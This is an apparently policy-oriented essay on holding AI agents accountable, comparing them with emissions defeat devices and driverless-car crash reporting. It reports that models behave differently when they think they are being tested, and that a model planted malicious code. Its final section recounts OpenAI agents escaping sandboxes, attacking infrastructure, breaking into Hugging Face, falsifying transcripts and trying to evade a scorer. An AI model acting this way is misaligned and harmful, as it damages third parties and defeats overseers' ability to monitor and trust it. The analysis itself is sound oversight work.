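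All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the reverse of Volkswagen's pattern. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. A model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its results did not change significantly. Telling it the test's true purpose changed the results a lot, and telling it a false purpose changed them a lot in the opposite direction.

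These findings are reassuring about real use, but they come from OpenAI, which decided for itself which real situations were comparable. Outsiders would need its logs to check.

A small experiment on another company's model found the pattern that regulators fear, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, since it took a couple of days and used a single environment. The result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because a line that mentions behaviour gives the model a good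 idea of what the test is about.

Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see what changes. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had recognised a test without mentioning it in about 29% of sessions. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with that recognition, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more and deceived people slightly more often. This is fairly direct evidence that awareness had improved the test results, though weakening the signals may also have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

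Cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives no comparable estimate, so readers learn how often awareness shaped a choice but not whether the choice became better or worse. A disclosure duty could require that estimate. The EPA's definition of a defeat device is a useful model because it depends on whether a device makes pollution controls less effective in normal driving. A rule for agents could likewise require developers to measure and report any difference between an agent's behavior in tests and in real use, without a regulator having to prove that anyone intended it.

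A model's belief that it is being tested does not excuse misconduct. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation, since it may hold the same belief when the people are real.

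Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Cohen and colleagues' proposal to ban some agents relies on this difficulty. More realistic tests would help. In 2025, leading models could hardly tell some simulated programming sessions from real ones, but evaluators will have to keep improving the simulations as models improve.

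### What publishing the code would show

Joshua Kroll and six co-authors argue in the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code, an apparently simple remedy for secret software, is neither sufficient nor necessary to hold an organisation to account for automated decisions.

Publishing source code is insufficient partly because experts can read a complicated program and still fail to predict what it will do. Computer scientists have proved that no method can predict the behaviour of every program. A program's behaviour also depends on data and settings that the code does not contain, like the values that carmakers entered into Bosch's software. And the public cannot tell whether the organisation runs the program it published. With an AI agent, the scaffold's code may be readable while most of the behaviour comes from the numbers that make up the model.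 Publishing those numbers would let outsiders experiment on the model, but they would still have to test it to learn what it does.

Publication can also do harm. A tax authority that revealed how it selects returns for audit would help people avoid being audited. Similarly, a developer that published its safety tests in full might find them in the next model's training data.

Kroll and colleagues think an organisation can prove some facts about a program while keeping it secret, so it need not publish the program. The organisation first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope in that nobody can see the rule inside and the organisation cannot replace it later. With each decision, it then supplies a mathematical proof that the sealed rule produced the result. One of their examples is the American visa lottery, in which the State Department had to annul a draw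 in 2011 because a faulty program had picked about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. With a suitable design, applicants could check that the draw had followed the announced procedure.

Such a proof shows that an organisation applied one rule to everybody, but the rule may still be bad. Volkswagen's software would have passed this check, since every car with a given version ran the same instructions.

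### Whether the tested version is the one in use

Volkswagen's test cars and showroom cars ran the same software but behaved differently, so comparing software versions would not have revealed the difference. An inspector of an AI model also has to check that the version tested is the version in use, because a developer can replace a model on its servers overnight.

The easiest check is to compare fingerprints of the model's file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, which serves as the fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The inspector records the fingerprint of the tested model and asks the developer for it again later. But a dishonest developer could calculate it from the tested file while running a different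 model for customers. Harmless changes, such as rounding the numbers to save memory, also alter the fingerprint, so a rule requiring an exact match would mean a new inspection for every small improvement.

In secure-hardware attestation, a server's chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads at startup and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer's device can check the signature before it sends anything. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software is on a public list. For AI chips that support this kind of protection, the published slowdowns are mostly a few per cent.

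Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the server. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which let anyone with physical access to a machine extract secret keys from widely used secure chips. This is a problem for inspection because the developer under inspection often controls the machines. Independent data centres or seals on the hardware could reduce the risk, at extra cost.

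A developer can avoid relying on the chip by proving mathematically that a particular answer came from the committed model, without revealing the model. This applies the method of Kroll and colleagues to AI, and it needs a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported generating each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The best models are much larger, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times in one task. A regulator could demand proofs for a small random sample of answers, provided the developer had already made an unalterable record of all its answers before learning which ones the regulator would choose.

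### Catching a substitute from outside

An outsider can check a deployed model without any cooperation by statistically comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Because models choose their words partly at random, the tester sends both the same questions many times and checks whether the two sets of answers could come from one source. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied such a test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of the models Meta had released. The researchers had a copy to compare because Meta publishes its models. For a closed model, an inspector would have to obtain reference answers during the original inspection.

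The number of answers needed depends on how different the substitute is and how often the company uses it. The table shows how many answers the inspector would need from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, if the tested model answers "yes" to a certain question half the time.

| What the company now runs | Share of "yes" answers | Answers needed from each side |
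|---|---|---|
| A different model that answers "yes" 70% of the time | 70% | about 90 |
| A similar model that answers "yes" 55% of the time | 55% | about 1,560 |
| The 70% model for one request in ten, the tested model for the rest | 52% | about 9,800 |

Using many questions would make the test more efficient. The test would still fail if the company recognised the inspector's account and served the tested model only to that account, so inspectors should send some requests through ordinary customers' accounts.

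A company may also switch models only for certain tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes how users complained in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside tester needed a day to establish that the model was unchanged and that an automatic filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Simple questions would not have revealed this. Anthropic's system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, showed that every successful attack in the company's own tests had run on the fallback model, so an inspector who examined only the main model would have missed them all.

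### The same model in a different agent

Confirming that the deployed model matches the tested one leaves the rest of the agent unchecked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. A certificate that named the model but not the safeguards would therefore cover two products with different risks.

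A changed tool or instruction can matter just as much, so Feng and colleagues would tie an autonomy certificate to both. To detect such a change, an inspector should fingerprint the system instructions, the scaffold's code, the list of tools and the default permissions as well as the model.

Some parts of an agent change too often to fingerprint. Its memory grows with every task, so the inspector could instead test the agent with a memory full of misleading notes. A fingerprint also can't cover the emails and web pages that the agent will read after the inspection, one of which may contain a prompt injection.

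## Mandatory crash reports from driverless cars

Some software failures appear only when people use the software, however carefully an inspector tests it. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, has required companies that put self-driving software on American roads to report crashes. The requirement is a standing order, so it applies to each new crash that meets its terms.

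### Who reports, and what

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) lists the companies that must comply with it, including carmakers, software firms and taxi fleet operators. It covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

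The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. A company must report if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact, so handing control back to the driver at the last moment does not remove the duty to report. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, such as a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts.

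NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The second, in May 2023, made some changes the industry had wanted, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explained. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

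| | Original order, 2021 | Rules in force now |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, hospital treatment, an opened airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist | One day, then an update on the tenth day | Five days, then updates only if the company learns something new; a pedestrian or cyclist counts only if hit |
| Crash with none of these, after which a truck tows a vehicle away | One day | Five days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
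| Any other crash under automated driving | Monthly, however slight the damage | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| A month without crashes | A report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one car | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 case for keeping the order, explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to have staff available every weekend, although NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency immediately about the most serious crashes. NHTSA now names 106 companies and expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking two hours. It estimates the total labour cost at $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company, which is low for an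 industry of this size.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version for no longer treating a tow-away as a reason to report a crash involving driver assistance. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to disclose. A company that wanted to hide a crash used to have to state in writing that it had nothing to report, but now it can stay silent. Outsiders can't tell whether that silence means there were no crashes or that some went unreported, an ambiguity they also face with "None found" in the AI Agent Index.

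NHTSA publishes the reports each month, with the company's name, the car's model and the circumstances of the crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. An outsider would need all three to work out why the software failed. A company that does not report "timely, fully, or truthfully" risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

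### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Firefighters freed her from under the car, and she survived with serious injuries.

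Cruise met several regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to investigate, later found that the employees at those meetings knew, or should have known, about the dragging. They planned to play the car's video without explaining it. Connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists, its first written report to NHTSA, and the update ten days later.

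California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, heard about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV says it received the full video only on 13 October, though Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video on 3 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software reacts after a collision.

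Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. These payments total about 1.5% of the maximum civil penalty in the current order. Losing its permits did far more damage to Cruise, which never again carried the public without a driver. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

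The standing order required Cruise to give a written account of the crash, and when the company left out the dragging, prosecutors could punish the omission. The dragging came to light because people outside the company had evidence of it. Firefighters had seen the injured woman under the car, some distance from where it had hit her. If the only evidence had been on Cruise's servers, the regulators might not have known what to ask for.

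A stronger rule would make companies preserve the recordings of every serious crash and submit them with the report, so that an official could compare the two. The required ten-day update, which NHTSA has since abolished, did not help with Cruise, because the company's update left out the same fact as its first report.

### Investigations and recalls

A recall of driverless cars is often a software update, and the owner may not have to take the car anywhere. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued its first recall in February 2024. Two of its cars in Phoenix had hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, as it was being towed backwards. Both cars ran the same software and misjudged the truck's movement in the same way. In May 2024, partly because of reports under the order, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. A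 year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with such barriers, though it had already corrected the software.

NHTSA also receives complaints from the public, so an investigation does not always begin with a company's report. In September 2026 it opened one into comma.ai, whose openpilot driver-assistance software people install in their own cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes five collisions with stopped vehicles. The order has named comma.ai since 2021, but such a company may not know about a crash unless the owner mentions it. On the web page that accompanies the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that makers of driver-assistance systems with good data links may report more crashes simply because they hear of more.

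Some recalls are based on evidence other than crash reports. In late 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had discovered and counted the violations using cameras on its buses.

### Crashes per mile

A count of crashes cannot show which company's cars are safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, examined the reports from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of the crashes serious enough for a police report, it attributed 89 to Waymo, 50 to Cruise and 10 to Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo might have the most because it drives badly or because it drives the most. To find out, one has to divide each company's crashes by the miles it drove, which the order does not require it to report.

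IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its cars had 64 of the 89 crashes while driving without a person in charge, over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had about 4 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance in a sample of only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

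The researchers' main task was to make companies' crash reports comparable with those of ordinary drivers. Companies had reported scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, and people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the remaining crashes because, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the 736 that were left.

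Waymo has published a larger analysis of its own, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures depend partly on how crashes are counted. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that, by a national estimate, are not reported to the police. The correction is reasonable, but without it the 82% would fall to about 74%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police statistics count vehicles that way. This keeps the comparison consistent but omits any collision a Waymo car caused between two other vehicles. The last row is based on only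 about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Deaths alone would be even harder to compare, since average American drivers would cause only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. This is reassuring because a company that chooses its own measures can favour flattering ones. Results for individual cities vary more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, while Waymo's analysis gives 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

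The outside check still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. Exaggerated mileage is unlikely to explain the 68% advantage, because Waymo would have had to overstate its miles threefold. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for other companies. NHTSA could fix this by requiring companies to report mileage under the order. Its 2024 settlement with Cruise already required that company to report its fleet size and miles.

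### Banned without a crash

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 and that another incident involved highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem returned despite the company's corrections. The public learned of the new order six days after the DMV issued it.

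Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to drive on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two recalls on the same day, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to the car news site Carscoops.

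Waymo's ban from California freeways does not contradict its crash figures, because the human crash rates in its analysis exclude freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents before the ban caused no collisions or injuries. If so, the federal order did not require Waymo to report any of them, even though a car driving among road workers could easily have killed someone.

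The crash-reporting order does not require companies to report incidents without a crash, though NHTSA can already investigate them. Federal regulators have also noticed this limitation. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the agency's head on a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, which can happen without a crash. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

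### A reportable event for software agents

Crashes suit mandatory reporting because they happen at a definite time and place, leave damage, and usually have a victim who can complain. Somebody will probably also notice if a software agent pays the wrong person or deletes a customer's files. But a job applicant rejected by a biased agent sees only an ordinary rejection, and a supplier may never learn that an agent made up a rival's bid.

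The EU's AI Act and some American state laws already require reports of certain serious AI incidents. The standing order could be a model for defining a narrower reportable event for agents, one that a company could recognise without first deciding who was at fault.

| Part of the rule | Driverless cars | A possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies named in the order | Named developers and large deployers |
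| Event | An impact with actual or alleged damage | A payment, deletion, publication or login outside the agent's permissions, or one that the user or a counterparty disputes; any attempt to disable a monitor, log or stop control |
| Link to the software | The system was on within 30 seconds of the impact | The agent, or another agent it started, took one of the steps that led to the event |
| Start of the deadline | Notice from any source, verified or not | The same, including complaints and the company's own alarms |
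| Deadline | Five days or monthly, by severity | Five days for large losses, exposed personal data or entry into outsiders' systems; monthly totals for the rest |
| Evidence | A written account, which the company may ask to withhold | A written account and the activity log, which the company must preserve |

The word "disputes" is important because users' instructions are often vague. In Shavit and colleagues' example, the agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan instead of cake ingredients had permission to make purchases, so a company could argue that it had merely misunderstood. NHTSA avoids this argument by requiring companies to report alleged damage, and requiring a report when a user complains could avoid it here too.

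A fixed time limit like the 30 seconds used for crash reports would work poorly for agents, because someone may discover weeks later that an agent deleted the only copy of a contract. Companies would have to trace the deletion through their logs, so a reporting rule would work only if they had kept them.

Most of what companies reported under the original order was too minor for the police, which is a reason not to require a full report on every small mistake. But minor events can reveal a fault that many copies share, as when two Waymo cars hit the same truck. Monthly totals by type of mistake would preserve that information with little work. The totals should also include attempts that a monitor blocked, which are the closest equivalent to a car entering a construction site without hitting anyone.

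Failures that nobody detects will go unreported, however a reportable failure is defined. Regulators would have to sample logs to find biased rankings and invented bids, much as the school district in Austin used its own cameras. Agents that people run on their own computers raise the same problem as openpilot, but worse, because the developer may not even know who the users are.

### What to divide by

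Crashes per mile is a fairly good measure for cars because every mile carries some risk of a crash. AI agents have no comparable unit. One task may be looking up a date, and another may be buying stock for a month. Incidents per tool call would be a less reliable measure, despite its apparent precision, because most calls are harmless and a developer could improve its rate by having the agent make more of them.

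The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two shopping agents make unauthorised payments, with these invented figures for one month.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments | 12 | 6 |
| All tool calls | 100 million | 20 million |
| All payments | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Unauthorised payments per million tool calls | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Unauthorised payments per million payments | 40 | 10 |

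A customer who lets Agent A buy something runs four times the risk, even though Agent A looks safer when incidents are counted per tool call. The denominator should therefore be the number of actions that could have gone wrong in the way the report describes, so that wrong payments are divided by all payments and wrong deletions by all deletions. Developers should also give separate figures for each autonomy level, since a person can catch an agent's mistake if it asks before paying. Comparing agents with people would be harder, because there is nothing like police records for the mistakes of human assistants.

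The reported rate also depends on how many failures a company detects. If one developer reports 40 events and its monitor catches 80% of the misconduct that inspectors plant, the true number is probably about 50. If another reports 10 but its monitor catches only 10%, the true number may be about 100. From the counts alone, the second developer would look four times safer, so a regulator should publish the detection rates beside the counts.

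Another advantage of using payments as the denominator is that banks and card companies keep their own records of them. A regulator could compare those records with a developer's total if the payments carried an agent identifier. Outsiders seldom have such records of tool calls, so an inflated total would be much harder to detect.

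## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the outside inquiry

Incident counts show how often agents fail but seldom explain why. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and how they had reasoned about it. OpenAI invited them, agreed on the questions with them beforehand and kept the right to redact their report. The inquiry is therefore also evidence of how much outsiders can learn when the company they are studying sets the terms.

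### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of text called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. But all the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, Artifactory, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet.

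About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on Artifactory during training, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
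| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alarm; staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had exposed online | OpenAI did not yet know |
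| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the connection to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible |

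KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI took nine days from the agents' first entry to recognise them as its own. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also used the computing environment of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI does not name.

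The June alarm was the best chance to prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The monitoring tool had detected the activity, but the people who received the alarm did not think it serious enough to stop a test. The rebuild in July closed the flaw the agents had used, but they found a different one within about a day of the restart.

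### How the inquiry worked

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an inquiry they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.

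The investigators worked mainly from the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators checked selected passages themselves and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

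OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out. To check how complete this set was, they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied every transcript from the period that matched a simple search for the message board. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and they estimate that the final data cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

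Any inspector who depends on a company's records could use the same check if there is a second source to compare them with. In this case, that source was the message board.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the specified flaw does not give access to the flag. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because it counted a task as solved without checking whether the agent had used the specified flaw to get the flag.

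Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they had a general method of producing the right flag for any task within four hours. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test had no automatic check of transcripts. But they had been told that only the specified flaw would count, and after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automatic scorer to review their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past the scorer they expected. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, as agents hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked.

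GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 and solutions or transcripts to about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely and consider the two motives hard to tell apart, so the figures support at most a rough ranking.

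In its own report, OpenAI gives the simpler explanation that the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions. That may describe the start of the episode better than its peak, because the agent that first asked the others for Hugging Face credentials wanted to open a private collection of another model's attempts at a similar test. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can keep the answers out of reach of agents that only want the answers, but agents that want to know how they are judged may probe any system that judges them, including a monitor.

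Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run, so that others could learn from the result. These agents had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One agent, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that the habit spread to channels it had not approved. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed any of this behavior.

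### Whether they knew they were crossing a line

In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. They found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of it. One agent wrote that its actions were outside the task, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing, then decided, "We should continue." These findings contradict early press coverage, including a July article in Fortune (2026) that said the agents were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not even have considered the work cheating.

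A sample that small can't show how common such reasoning was. There is better evidence that it seldom changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, saying it would be social engineering, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. Both were working from a computer that agents had broken into.

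A scan of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some decided it was not their task, and one wrote that there was no user to notify. None of them searched for a way to report, so they might not have used a reporting channel, but OpenAI could have provided one and told the agents when to use it.

The agents knew they were in a test, and this gave them a reason to behave badly. Hsu and Arnesen had similarly found that OpenAI's models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real work. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would treat a customer. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than a hundred. The investigators did not examine that claim.

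### False entries in the transcripts

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent successfully falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering, or about half under looser criteria. Many also wanted to delete earlier entries, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

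The seven per cent figure is a minimum, because the scan that produced it missed at least one agent known to have done this. An earlier scan for deception had overlooked the practice. Skilful falsifications would also be harder to find than clumsy ones. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler cases and found none, and they think they would have found some intermediate attempts if more ambitious ones had worked.

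The agents aimed these efforts at the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of an intention to deceive people, such as a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The agents also left their written reasoning alone and described their plans in it quite openly. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there. If so, OpenAI has a good reason to continue that policy, since the reasoning helped expose the false entries.

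OpenAI's report contradicts the inquiry by stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The false entries were in the transcripts that OpenAI had given the investigators, who took them to be the authoritative record. OpenAI may keep another log that the agents could not reach, or it may have meant that no attempt had misled a grader. Neither report resolves the conflict, because the two came out on the same day and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. A regulator would need to know which log OpenAI meant and who could write to it.

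### Who controlled the inquiry

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer report covers much less ground. Its seven questions are which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair, but its answer was likely to shift some of the blame to the test.

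The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. On all of these, the public has only OpenAI's account. For example, the company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, and a monitor can be expected to do well on a case its designers already know.

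OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

The investigators also could not run that model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible containment measure, but it prevented the most useful experiment, recreating the situation and changing one thing at a time. For instance, nobody could test whether the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face if their instructions had described the scorer correctly.

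The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which agents running on the same model had taken part. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, for example, did not make clear that the change was malicious. They did not catch it lying, but admit that they might have missed a lie. A model from another company would not have had this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's product access to its unredacted transcripts. Without any AI, the investigators could not have done the work in the time available.

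A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticizes OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The investigators provide some evidence for this in a footnote. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

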